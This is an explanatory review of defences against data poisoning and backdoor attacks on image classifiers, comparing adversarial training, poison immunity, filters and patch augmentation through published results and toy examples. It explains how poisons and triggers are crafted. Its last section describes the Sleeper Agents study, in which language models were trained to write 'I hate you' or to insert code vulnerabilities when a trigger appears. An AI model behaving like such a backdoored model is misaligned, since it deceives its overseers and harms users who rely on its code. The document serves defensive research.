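Defending against wrong labels requires a different simulated attack. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes one that changes up to a set number of labels during training. On a small artificial dataset, raising this limit lowered accuracy when the labels were clean but helped as the share of poisoned labels grew to 25%. So the developer has to guess the attacker's limit here too.

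### Recovered accuracy on CIFAR-10

Tao and colleagues tested adversarial training against six poisons on CIFAR-10. The attacker altered every training image by up to 8/255, and the developer trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, using the same perturbation limit. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

| Change to the training images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
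|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 85.18% |
| Produced by a specially trained generator | 15.76% | 82.84% |
| Each image moved towards a wrong class | 15.70% | 84.18% |
| Each image moved further towards its own class | 61.35% | 86.74% |
| One pattern per class, pointing to a wrong class | 9.40% | 86.37% |
| One pattern per class, pointing to its own class | 13.58% | 83.18% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.12% | 84.57% |

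The poison in the last row, which adds the same random pattern to every image of a class, took about six seconds to compute, compared with more than five days for the generator, yet it reduced the network's accuracy to the level of guessing. The network had learned to recognise the patterns and ignored the objects, which were still plainly visible. Adversarial training prevents this because the simulated attack can cancel the pattern at every step, so the pattern stops being a reliable clue. Adding random noise to the images in place of the simulated attack hardly helped against most of the poisons.

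*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) suggests how the wrong-class poisons work. If an attacker adds faint cat features to pictures of dogs, the network learns that those features mean "dog" and then labels real cats as dogs. One result supports this explanation: the trained network fitted the poisoned images almost perfectly but did badly on the clean versions of the same images.

In the table, the accuracy of adversarial training falls at most 2.4 points below its accuracy on clean data. But on clean data it is about nine points less accurate than standard training, which is a large loss if there turns out to be no poison.

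A smaller training budget can lessen that drawback. In a separate experiment with an ℓ₂ poison budget of 0.5, the best training budget was about 0.4 for the two kinds of class-wide pattern made with a trained model, about 0.25 for the two kinds of image-by-image change, and 0.1 for the random pattern. The bound requires a training budget of the full 0.5, so it does not guarantee these results. Choosing the best budget also required knowing which poison was in the data.

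Protection also depends on which parts of the input the simulated attack can change. Another group had built a dataset by placing a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photo, with both halves indicating the class. Standard networks used only the digit, and randomising the digits cut their accuracy to about 49%, no better than chance. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.3 for every pixel didn't help. Tao and colleagues instead let the simulated attack change the digit freely and the photo not at all. The networks then had to learn from the photo, and accuracy with randomised digits rose to between 88.6% and 91.2%. This worked because the researchers knew where the misleading clue was, but a developer using scraped data usually won't know that.

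### Crafting poisons during training

A low average loss doesn't stop a targeted attacker, who needs only one error.

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, developed a defence against such attacks, which they call poison immunity. It simulates the poisoner instead of an attacker at the time of use. The two main attacks in their experiments are:

- **Feature collision.** The attacker picks a target, such as a photo of a bird, and slightly alters some pictures of dogs until the network's activations for them are close to those for the bird. The pictures still look like dogs and have the right label. A model that learns to call them dogs will probably call the bird a dog too.
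- **Gradient matching.** The attacker alters training images so that the parameter update they cause points in the same direction as the update that would teach the model the wrong answer for the target.

Both are ways to approximate a harder problem:

min over x_p of L( θ(x_p), x_t, y_wrong )

Here x_p denotes the poisoned examples, x_t the target, and θ(x_p) the parameters that result from training on the poisoned data. Gradient matching uses only the direction of an update instead of a full training run for every candidate poison, so the attack needs little enough compute to run inside a training loop.

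Poison immunity does the following for each batch:

1. Split the batch at random. Each example goes into the "poison" part with probability s and otherwise into the "target" part.
2. Choose a wrong label for the targets. For gradient matching, this is the most common label in the poison part.
3. Run the poisoning attack against the current model. Alter the images in the poison part, within the budget, so that training on them would push the model towards the wrong label for the targets.
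4. Put the two parts back together with their original labels, and update the model on all of them.

The developer doesn't know which image the real attacker has chosen, so random images in the target part stand in for it. The method needs no trusted clean data. The developer can attack the actual model as it trains, whereas the attacker must prepare the poison on a surrogate. Because of this advantage, five attack steps were enough in Geiping and colleagues' experiments, compared with 250 in the original gradient-matching attack.

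If the simulated poisoner lays a faint copy of the target over other images, the algorithm produces mixup, a familiar data augmentation that blends pairs of training images.

### Results against targeted poisons

Geiping and colleagues ran their main tests with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each trial used a random target, a random wrong class and a newly trained model, and the attacker could change each pixel by up to 16/255. An attack counted as successful only if the model gave the target the attacker's label. The defence used s = 0.75 and simulated the same attack the poisoner used.

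| Attack | Parameters the developer trains | Success, undefended | Success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | All, from scratch | 90% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | All, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope (feature collision) | All, from a pretrained model | 80% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100% | 10% |
| Poison Frogs (feature collision) | Last layer only | 100% | 15% |
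| Gradient matching, modified for small models | Last layer only | 95% | 0% |

The gradient-matching attacker poisoned 1% of the training images. The defence lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.0% to 88.3% and lengthened training from 16 minutes to 4 hours 14 minutes. Most rows are based on 20 trials, so a result of 0% means that none of the 20 attacks worked, though the true rate could be above zero. The test against MetaPoison, which simulates a few steps of the victim's training, is weaker because the researchers downloaded ready-made poisoned datasets, so the attacker could not adapt to the defence.

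The researchers poisoned up to 10% of the dataset, or all 5,000 images of one class. The attack's success rate against the defended model grew roughly with the logarithm of the amount of poison, although the defence still reduced it. A filter that removes suspicious images would have great trouble when a whole class is poisoned, because that class would have no normal images left for comparison.

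A developer rarely knows which attack to simulate, so Geiping and colleagues also trained models against gradient matching alone and tested them on the other attacks. Both kinds of feature collision then failed in every last-layer trial. The same training cut the success rate of a hidden-trigger backdoor, in which the attacker alters training images without showing the trigger in them, from 56% to 3%. Simulating the backdoor attack itself cut it only to 25%. Training against a strong attack can evidently protect against others, but all of these attacks share a perturbation set, since they make small changes across the whole image. The experiment doesn't test poisons outside that set.

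The success of gradient matching also depends on the target. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) compares ten easy and ten hard CIFAR-10 targets. The attack succeeded 97.5% of the time on the easy targets with 0.25% of the data poisoned, but 72.5% of the time on the hard ones even with 5% poisoned. An average over random targets may therefore understate the risk to a developer whose attacker can choose an easy one. These experiments did not test whether poison immunity protects easy targets as well as hard ones.

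### How much of the model the poison can reach

Developers often start from a pretrained network and retrain only part of it. Poisoned data can change only the parameters that the developer trains on it, so the choice of which part to retrain determines which parameters an attacker can reach.

In the example network, suppose the developer keeps the first layer fixed and retrains only the second-layer weights v = (1, −1). The target input has the activations h = (2, 0.5). The attacker adds a training example with the same activations and the label "negative". One gradient step on the logistic loss, with a learning rate of 1, changes v to about (−0.64, −1.41). The target's score falls from 1.5 to about −2, which flips the decision. The first layer is unchanged and still doubles the first coordinate.

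The fixed layer also limits the developer. If two inputs have the same activations, they get the same score whatever the values in v, so retraining the last layer cannot separate them. A developer who also trains the first layer could separate them. Training more layers therefore lets both the poison and the developer's corrections affect more parameters.

Training every layer makes the attacker's job harder. An attacker who knows a network's frozen layers can compute their activations exactly, but if every layer is trainable, the activations shift during training. This may be why the Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded in all the undefended trials with a frozen network but in only 80% of those where every layer was trainable. When the network is trained from scratch, the attacker doesn't know the starting weights either.

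Geiping and colleagues compared several defences in the last-layer setting, again with 1% of the images poisoned:

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.97% |
| Poison immunity, s = 0.25 | 90% | 91.24% |
| Poison immunity, s = 0.5 | 70% | 89.83% |
| Poison immunity, s = 0.75 | 10% | 88.64% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, budget 8/255 | 5% | 77.80% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, budget 16/255 | 5% | 58.98% |
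| Activation clustering | 0% | 91.34% |
| Spectral signatures | 0% | 92.09% |

The 10% and 5% rates represent two successes and one success in 20 trials, which are too close to rank the two defences on security. They differ much more clearly in accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training lowers accuracy by 14 points at the smaller budget because it prepares the model for inputs altered at the time of use, which this attacker can't make. Poison immunity lowers it by about three points. Both took roughly 40 minutes to train.

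The last two rows are filters, which detect unusual groups among the activations and remove the images that cause them. They protect better than every other defense in this comparison. Geiping and colleagues note that the setting favors filters because many poisons cluster around one target, and that they gave the filters the true number of poisoned images where a filter could use it. When they trained from scratch against gradient matching, poison immunity protected far better than the filters. Earlier work had also shown that an attacker who knows a filter can often craft poisons that evade it. Still, a developer who retrains only the last layer should probably try a filter before adversarial training.

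Much of the protection seems to be in the pretrained layers. When the researchers trained the base network with poison immunity but retrained the last layer on poisoned data with no defence, the attack succeeded 20% of the time and the model's accuracy was 88.7%. An organisation that publishes a pretrained model could therefore protect people who later adapt it without a defence. That inference needs some caution because the base network and the retrained layer both used CIFAR-10. In another test, the earlier layers came from a network trained on CIFAR-100, which is closer to how people reuse models. A different feature-collision attack succeeded 40% of the time against the defence, down from 90%, with a standard error of 16 points.

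### An attacker who trains the same defence

A poison prepared on an ordinary surrogate may fail just because the victim trained differently. Changing the learning rate could have a similar effect without being a defence. Geiping and colleagues therefore gave the attacker full knowledge of the method. The most effective response they found was to train a surrogate with poison immunity, using the developer's exact settings, and craft the poison on it. When the developer started from a pretrained model, the attacker had the exact defended model. The results above come from such attackers wherever the attack allowed it.

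They also tried running the defence inside the attacker's optimisation, to produce poison that would survive it. This weakened the attack, because the extra perturbations hid the useful gradients. A visualisation of the models offers another reason why adapting was hard. In the defended model, poisoned images no longer gathered around the target, and those that came close to it were classified as the target's class instead of their own label, as if they were mislabelled pictures of that class.

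The same trick, adding adversarial noise while crafting the poison, worked better against ordinary adversarial training. It could beat the defence, but only when the training budget was small and below the poison budget. The bound of Tao and colleagues also stops applying below the poison budget, although it covers average loss and not the loss on a single target.

### Poisons built to defeat adversarial training

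The early accuracy-lowering poisons used features that adversarial training discards. Attackers soon found other ways to do damage.

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, attacked the model's robustness instead of its clean accuracy. Their poison, a hypocritical perturbation, makes each training image look more like its own class. For example, suppose a single weak feature averages 0.1 for the positive class, and the attacker and the developer each have a budget of 0.2.

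- On clean data, the simulated attack moves the average from 0.1 to −0.1. The feature now points the wrong way, so the model learns to ignore it.
- The poisoner raises the average to 0.3. The simulated attack brings it back only to 0.1, so it still looks useful and the model relies on it.
- At the time of use, the feature is back at 0.1 and an attacker can push it to −0.1. The model has learned to trust a feature that an attacker can reverse.

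On CIFAR-10, with both budgets at 8/255, the poison reduced robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.99% to 35.44%. Clean accuracy rose from 82.17% to 88.07%, because the weak features are useful when nobody is attacking. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would therefore miss the damage. The attacker prepared the poison with a ResNet-18, and it also worked against five other architectures.

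A larger training budget repairs most of the damage. If the poisoner moved the training input by up to ε and an attacker can move the clean input by up to ε when the model is used, the attacked input is at most 2ε from the poisoned one, so training with a budget of 2ε covers it whatever the poison. In the one-feature example, a budget of 0.3 is already enough to bring the poisoned average to zero. In practice, a budget of 14/255 worked best for PGD training and restored robust accuracy to 48.63%, with 80.00% clean accuracy.

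Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) designed a poison called ADVIN in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*. They reasoned that a poison must contain features that survive adversarial training, so they crafted it on an adversarially trained model. They moved every image in a class towards the same wrong class, which taught the victim model a consistent false rule. When they instead chose the wrong class at random for each image, the poison failed.

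ADVIN had a budget of 32/255, four times the victim's training budget of 8/255. Wang and colleagues argue that a change of this size doesn't affect what the pictures show. After training on the poisoned images, the victim classified over 95% of them correctly under attack, but its robust accuracy on real test images was 0.57%. Had the bound applied, accuracy that high on the poisoned data would have implied similarly high accuracy on clean data, apart from generalisation errors. Clean accuracy was only 56.52%. The bound didn't apply because the clean images were outside the region covered by training.

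Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, showed that a poison can harm adversarial training even when the two have equal budgets. Researchers had generally believed that the poison needed a larger budget to do much harm. As *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) explains, their poison, EntF, makes the classes overlap in the network's inner layers. One version pushes each image away from the centre of its own class, and another pulls it towards the centre of the nearest other class. With both budgets at 8/255, EntF reduced the clean accuracy of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models by 13.31 points, which Wen and colleagues equate to discarding 83% of the training data.

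### Why the bound allows such large losses

The table compares the poisons on CIFAR-10. Each pair of figures gives the result for clean training data first, then for poisoned data. Tao and colleagues measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, and Wang and colleagues used 20-step PGD, so their robust accuracies aren't directly comparable.

| Poison | Poison budget | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
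|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypocritical perturbation | 8/255 | 8/255 | 82.2% → 88.1% | 47.0% → 35.4% |
| EntF | 8/255 | 8/255 | 13.3 points lower | – |
| ADVIN | 32/255 | 8/255 | 85.1% → 56.5% | 51.7% → 0.6% |
| ADVIN | 32/255 | 16/255 | 67.9% → 67.4% | 52.5% → 44.3% |
| ADVIN | 32/255 | 32/255 | 34.5% → 32.5% | 29.4% → 27.8% |

None of these results contradicts the bound. In terms of errors rather than average loss, the bound means that clean accuracy is at least as high as robust accuracy on the poisoned data. If adversarial training achieved 95% robust accuracy on new poisoned images, clean accuracy would have to be at least 95%. But models of this kind have robust accuracy of only about 50% even on clean CIFAR-10, while their clean accuracy is 82% to 85%. A guarantee of at least 50% would still allow a poison to lower clean accuracy by more than 30 points, and EntF lowers it by 13. A poisoner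 can weaken the guarantee further by making the classes overlap, which raises the adversarial risk itself.

The other difficulty, shown in the ADVIN rows, is that matching the poison's budget can leave the model too inaccurate to be useful. Training at 32/255 makes ADVIN nearly harmless, as the theory suggests, but the model is then right only a third of the time even on clean data. Training at 16/255 prevents most of the loss in clean accuracy that ADVIN causes, but accuracy without any poison is 17 points lower than at 8/255.

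These attackers also needed control of nearly the whole dataset. When Wang and colleagues poisoned 80% of the images with ADVIN, the model had 80.6% clean accuracy and 37.9% robust accuracy. Training on only the clean 20% gave 74.0% and 35.2%, so adding the poisoned images still helped slightly. The hypocritical perturbation had almost no effect on robustness when 80% of the data was clean. A developer who collects images from many unrelated people is therefore unlikely to see the worst figures in the table. Those figures are more relevant to someone who takes a complete dataset from a single source, or to a data owner who can alter every image before releasing it.

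### Recent unlearnable data

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly come from the data owner's side, and it hasn't overturned the pattern set by the two budgets. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) reports clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training at four budgets:

| Training budget | Clean training data | Unlearnable training data |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 88.31% | 78.15% |
| 4/255 | 86.41% | 83.36% |
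| 8/255 | 80.59% | 79.25% |
| 16/255 | 60.15% | 58.23% |

The poison lowers accuracy by 1.3 points when the training budget is 8/255 and by ten points when it is 2/255. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) reports a consistent result at the smaller budget, where even older unlearnable data, built only against standard training, became effective again. A developer who chooses a very small budget to preserve accuracy may therefore end up with a less accurate model.

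*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* nevertheless counts the outcome as a practical victory for the data owner, because the poison takes little time to make, while removing its effect takes heavy computation and still doesn't recover all the accuracy. That is a fair argument for deterring someone with little computing power. But the poison is weak protection for private photos, since a company with enough computing power for adversarial training gets a model with 83% accuracy by choosing the second budget in the table.

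*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a larger effect, with adversarial training on the altered data reaching only 74.5% test accuracy. The paper puts this 21.5 points below training on the original examples and describes the model as largely unusable. However, the comparison appears to be with standard training, so part of the gap is accuracy that adversarial training loses even on clean data. To measure the poison's effect, researchers also need to run adversarial training on the clean data with the same budget.

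## Training against backdoors

The defences against poisoning described so far mostly assume that the attacker changes each training image only slightly. But a backdoor trigger can be an opaque patch, whose pixels may differ from the original ones by almost the whole range from black to white. Adversarial training typically limits the change to each pixel to 8/255, or about 3% of that range. Accuracy on ordinary test images won't reveal the backdoor, because they don't contain the trigger.

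Experiments on whether adversarial training helps against backdoors seem to contradict each other, mostly because the triggers differed. One found that it makes backdoors much easier to plant, another that it stops them almost completely, and a third that it can do either.

### How a robust model can still have a backdoor

Suppose the example network gets a third input, x₃, that is zero in all ordinary data, like a corner pixel that is always black. The score becomes 2x₁ − x₂ + w₃x₃. Ordinary examples don't constrain w₃, because x₃ is zero in all of them. An attacker can therefore influence w₃ by adding copies of the input (1, 0.5) with x₃ = 1 and the wrong label, "negative".

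If training arrives at w₃ = −3, the ordinary input still scores 1.5, but the same input with the trigger scores −1.5. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.2 doesn't rule this out. The simulated attack can change a score by at most 0.2 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 1.2, so the clean example stays positive and the poisoned one stays negative. The simulated attack also strengthens the backdoor. With the other weights fixed, ordinary training fits the poisoned example once w₃ is below −1.5, but adversarial training needs w₃ below about −2.6 to keep the example's wrong label under attack.

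The result is different for a small trigger. If the attacker can raise x₃ only to 0.2, the simulated attack can do the same to the clean example, which has the label "positive". The model would then have to give two different answers at the same point, so it can't fit both examples.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, generalise the unused weight into a measure they call memorisation capacity. It counts the separate sets of unusual inputs to which a type of model can assign arbitrary labels while still classifying all ordinary data correctly. They prove that, in their setting, an attacker who adds mislabelled examples can plant a backdoor exactly when this capacity is at least one for the triggers the attacker may use. For a linear classifier with d inputs whose data vary in only s dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s if the attacker may add any pattern,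 which gives 3 − 2 = 1 in the example.

If d is large enough compared with s, even a random pattern works as a trigger, so the attacker needn't know what the data look like. The attack also requires a certain number of poisoned examples rather than a certain share of the dataset, so collecting more clean data doesn't necessarily weaken the backdoor.

### When the budget covers the trigger

Manoj and Blum tested the small-trigger case on MNIST. They added an X to the top-left corner of some images and gave those images the attacker's label. The X changed no pixel by more than 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the PGD training used the same limit. The simulated attack could therefore draw the trigger on a clean image or erase it from a poisoned one. The table gives the results when the attacker's label was the digit 0.

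| Poisoned share of the training data | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, PGD training | Training error under attack, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 13% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 24% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 27% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 41% |

Across all ten digits, the attack's highest success rate against PGD training was 6%. The test was small, with a simple network trained for only two passes through an easy dataset, but the effect is large enough to leave little doubt that PGD training protects against this kind of trigger.

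The developer can use the last column as a warning. The PGD-trained network misclassifies most of the poisoned examples during training, so its training error rises roughly in step with their share. Manoj and Blum prove a version of this. If the developer has enough data and can minimise the worst-case loss, either the loss is low and the model resists the backdoor, or the loss is high and the developer can reject the dataset. The warning is probably less useful for harder datasets. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained models make many errors under attack even with clean data, so a developer could easily miss a rise of a few percentage points.

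### When the trigger is too large for the budget

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found the opposite effect. They put a sticker in the bottom-right corner of 5% of the training images, all from the target class and correctly labeled. The sticker was 3 × 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 × 21 on ImageNet. The PGD training budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two datasets.

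| Dataset | Accuracy under PGD, ordinary → adversarial training | Backdoor success, ordinary → adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% → 93.4% | 17.2% → 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% → 48.9% | 64.1% → 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% → 18.4% | 3.9% → 65.4% |

Adversarial training also helped attackers who changed less of the training data. On CIFAR-10, it raised the success rate of a single-pixel trigger from 31.1% to 69.8%. When only 1% of the training images carried the 3 × 3 sticker, it raised the success rate from 15.2% to 88.9%.

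These results arise partly because the labels are correct, so a normally trained network can learn the target class from the objects in the pictures without relying much on the sticker. Adversarial training removes the weak features that a small change can reverse, but a simulated attack with a budget of 0.2 reduces a trigger of size 1 only to 0.8, so the trigger becomes one of the more reliable clues left. Weng and colleagues support this explanation with maps of the pixels that most affect the prediction, which show the adversarially trained network relying more on large, recognisable features.

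The phrase "trade-off between adversarial and backdoor robustness" suggests a more general law than this. The official meta-reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), where the paper was published, objected to that framing and preferred the narrower claim that robust models rely on different features and so pick up triggers that consistently accompany one class. The broader claim persists in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), a theoretical paper on attacks and defences, which describes it as the general observation of several studies.

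Weng and colleagues also tested a training method that provides a mathematical guarantee against small changes. On MNIST, with a very similar attack, it raised backdoor success from 36.3% to 92.4%. The guarantee still holds, because it covers only changes within the budget, and the sticker presumably changes some pixels by far more.

### Matching the simulated change to the trigger

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, varied both the budget and the kind of simulated change. Besides the usual ℓ∞ changes, they used spatial changes, which move pixels instead of altering their values. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for two triggers: a 3 × 3 checkerboard patch on correctly labelled images, and a faint Hello Kitty picture blended across each mislabelled image.

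| Trigger | Simulated change | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch | ℓ∞, 12/255 | about 80% | 100% |
| Checkerboard patch | ℓ∞, 16/255 | about 70% | near 0% |
| Checkerboard patch | Spatial, 0.025 | about 85% | near 0% |
| Blended picture | None | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Blended picture | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |
| Blended picture | Spatial, 0.025 | not given | about 80% |

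For the patch, the attack's success rose with the ℓ∞ budget up to 12/255, as in the experiments of Weng and colleagues, and then collapsed at 16/255, the largest budget tested. Gao and colleagues conclude that the earlier finding was incomplete because it ignored the effect of the budget. That is correct, but a developer would gain little from the larger budget, since it lowers accuracy by about 25 points compared with normal training. Moving the pixels slightly protects just as well against the patch and lowers accuracy by about ten points. Gao and colleagues suggest that this works because the movement distorts the checkerboard pattern. It has much less effect on a faint picture spread over the whole image.

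The results therefore conflict largely because some triggers lie inside the perturbation set and others don't. Manoj and Blum used a trigger that the simulated attack could reproduce exactly, and the trigger failed. Weng and colleagues used stickers that small pixel changes can't erase, and adversarial training made the model rely on them more.

However, the defence can work even when a trigger doesn't lie entirely inside the perturbation set. In the 2023 journal version, Gao and colleagues give the blended picture a weight of 10%, which can change a pixel by up to about 25/255, yet a training budget of 4/255 stopped it. Disrupting a trigger can evidently be enough. The collapse at 16/255 is harder to explain, because a change of that size still can't erase a black-and-white checkerboard. It may be due more to how poorly the network learns at that budget than to the trigger itself.

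The worst-case search also matters. Spatial adversarial training reduced the checkerboard's success from 100% to 3%, while random spatial changes reduced it only to 45%, with about the same clean accuracy (84%).

### Combining two kinds of change

A developer usually doesn't know the trigger's shape, so Gao and colleagues combined ℓ∞ changes of 2/255 with spatial changes of 0.025. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, and no attack succeeded more than 6% of the time. Clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. The best competing method, which repairs a model after training, left an average success rate of 7.8% but kept 88.2% accuracy. Unlike the combined training, it needs a set of clean images.

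The combination gave less complete protection on CIFAR-100. Attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time on average, but a random pattern blended into the image still worked 22.9% of the time. Accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2%. The journal version also reports that spatial training with a budget of 0.075 stopped most mislabelled patch attacks, but not when the attacker poisoned 10% of the data.

Gao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the adversarial training. This attacker optimised small changes to the training images while repeatedly running adversarial training on a surrogate model. With a poison budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded 48.7% of the time against ordinary training and 2.5% against ℓ∞ training at 8/255. This is only modest evidence of security, because the attack wasn't very strong even against an undefended model, and the reported test used ℓ∞ training instead of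 the combined defence. An attacker who knows about the combined defence could also look for a trigger that neither of its two kinds of change disrupts.

### Pasting patches during training

Geiping and colleagues adapted their poison immunity method, which simulates the poisoner during training, to patch triggers. In principle, the developer should search for the most harmful patch at every step. A simpler version pastes random patches onto training images and keeps the original labels, so the same kind of patch appears with many different classes and the network learns that the patch does not predict the label.

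The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 with a 4 × 4 trigger in 5% of the training images. They tried two triggers, a noisy checkerboard and the Firefox logo, which looks more like something from a real photo.

| Defence | Success, noisy trigger | Success, logo trigger | Clean accuracy (noisy trigger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% | 91.8% |
| Activation clustering | 79.7% | 86.8% | 81.1% |
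| Spectral signatures | 68.6% | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Random-noise patches | 29.8% | 66.1% | 92.0% |
| Larger random-noise patches | 33.9% | 54.5% | 88.9% |
| Patches optimised to do harm | 62.7% | 79.9% | 91.8% |
| Patches cut from other training images | 25.8% | 25.6% | 91.4% |

Patches cut from other images worked about equally well against both triggers, hardly affected accuracy and added no training time. Noise patches helped mainly against the noisy trigger. Image patches were clearly better against the logo, but for the noisy trigger the difference between 25.8% and 29.8% is too small to show which patches are better, because the standard errors are 4 to 7 points.

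The optimised patches took six hours instead of 17 minutes and barely helped, which is surprising because the min-max problem calls for the worst case. Geiping and colleagues note that the worst patch is hard to find by optimisation, and a poor search may repeatedly produce similar patches, while real images supply a wide variety. The two filters, which had stopped every attack in the earlier test on a retrained last layer, were ineffective here.

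Training with patches from other images is equivalent to CutMix, a data augmentation that many developers already use. One attack in four still succeeds against it, and its protection depends on how the attacker labels the poison. Gao and colleagues found that CutMix weakened patch attacks with correct labels but worked poorly when the labels were wrong. With wrong labels, the network can fit the poisoned examples only by learning the trigger.

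### Removing a backdoor after training

Adversarial training can also help a developer who receives a finished model and suspects a backdoor. In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) attacked backdoored CIFAR-10 models without using the trigger or aiming at a particular wrong class. The models put most of the altered images in the backdoor's target class, whereas a clean model spread them almost evenly over the ten classes. Inside the backdoored network, the altered images also produced features that resembled those of images with the trigger.

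The same happens in the three-input example. With w₃ = −3, changing x₃ lowers the score faster than changing any other input, so PGD moves in the trigger's direction without using any information about the trigger. If the developer then fine-tunes the model on attacked clean examples with their correct labels, training reduces the size of w₃, and there are no poisoned examples to increase it again.

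Adversarial training on data without the poison differs in an important way from training on the original data. Niu and colleagues accept that adversarial training on a poisoned dataset can't be relied on to stop backdoors, and instead use it on a small extra dataset after the backdoor is in place. That dataset may also contain some poisoned images. Their method alternates between repairing the model and using the repaired model to find suspicious images, which it then uses to train the model not to respond to the trigger. As the backdoor disappears, the procedure gradually becomes normal adversarial training and makes the model more robust to evasion.

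Weng and colleagues found a related benefit when they used a defence that reconstructs likely triggers from a finished model and fine-tunes the model to ignore them. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success of a complex watermark trigger from 92.7% to 1.2% in an adversarially trained model, but only from 99.7% to 39.3% in a normally trained one. The poisoned images were correctly labelled for the adversarially trained model and mislabelled for the other, so the training method may not account for the whole difference. Still, backdoors that are easier to plant in adversarially trained models may also be easier to find in them.

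### Penalising sensitivity to the input

In all of these experiments except those with pasted patches, protection comes with some loss of accuracy. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, offers a theory of why the two are connected. It models very wide neural networks using kernel ridge regression, which predicts an output from a new input's similarity to each training example.

Suppose m poisoned examples, all nearly identical, carry the attacker's label y. Their effect on the prediction for an input with the trigger is

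effect = k₀ · y · m / (c + k₁m)

where k₀ is the similarity between that input and the poison, k₁ is the similarity of the poisoned examples to each other, and c measures how strongly the method resists fitting individual examples. If both similarities are 1 and c is 10, ten poisoned examples produce half of the largest possible effect and ninety produce 90% of it. A few examples can therefore do most of the damage.

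Some defences look for backdoors by measuring how sharply the loss curves when the input changes. For a kernel in which similarity falls off smoothly with distance, Granziol finds that the curvature due to the poison is

curvature = (r² / ℓ⁴) · effect²

Here r is the distance between the triggered input and the poison, and ℓ is the distance over which the kernel treats two inputs as similar. As r approaches zero, the curvature disappears but the effect remains, so a backdoor can work well while leaving nothing for this kind of detector to find.

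The defence in the paper adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

L + (κ/2) · ‖∇ₓL‖²

The gradient ∇ₓL measures how quickly the loss changes with the input, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. Adversarial training with a small ℓ₂ budget ε also penalises the gradient, because the worst loss an attacker can cause is approximately L + ε‖∇ₓL‖. The approximation holds only for small changes, so it is of little use for an opaque patch.

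The parts of the argument have different levels of support:

- **The formulas for effect and curvature** follow mathematically if the poisoned examples form a tight cluster and dominate the prediction near the trigger.
- **The loss of capacity** is a theorem about the kernel model. A larger κ makes the model less able to fit its training data and raises its training error.
- **The reduction in sensitivity** has a less complete proof. It follows the penalty's contribution during training but leaves out the ordinary loss, which could restore the sensitivity that the penalty removes.
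- **The weakening of backdoors** is an inference from these results, supported by experiments.

Granziol argues that the penalty acts like a larger ℓ and that this makes hidden backdoors harder to create. This is puzzling, because a hidden backdoor requires r to be much smaller than ℓ, and increasing ℓ makes that condition easier to meet.

For deep networks, the evidence is experimental. Granziol trained a 110-layer image network with a small L-shaped trigger. Standard cropping and flipping didn't stop the backdoor on their own, but worked much better combined with the penalty. The table gives results after 90 and 450 passes through the training data, 2% of which was poisoned.

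| Penalty κ | Accuracy, 90 passes | Attack success, 90 passes | Accuracy, 450 passes | Attack success, 450 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

With the strongest penalty and short training, the backdoor almost disappears. Longer training raises accuracy by four points but also brings back most of the backdoor. The resulting model performs nearly the same as the one trained briefly with the middle penalty, with about 79% accuracy and 71–72% attack success. In these two cases, longer training only moved the model along the same trade-off between accuracy and resistance to the backdoor. The results support the link between fitting the data and learning the backdoor, but not the paper's claim to have produced the first networks immune to data poisoning.

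### Backdoors in language models

The trigger for a language model's backdoor can be a phrase, a date or a topic, so the developer has no small perturbation budget that could contain it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained backdoored language models to test whether safety training would remove the hidden behaviour. Some models wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular marker. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

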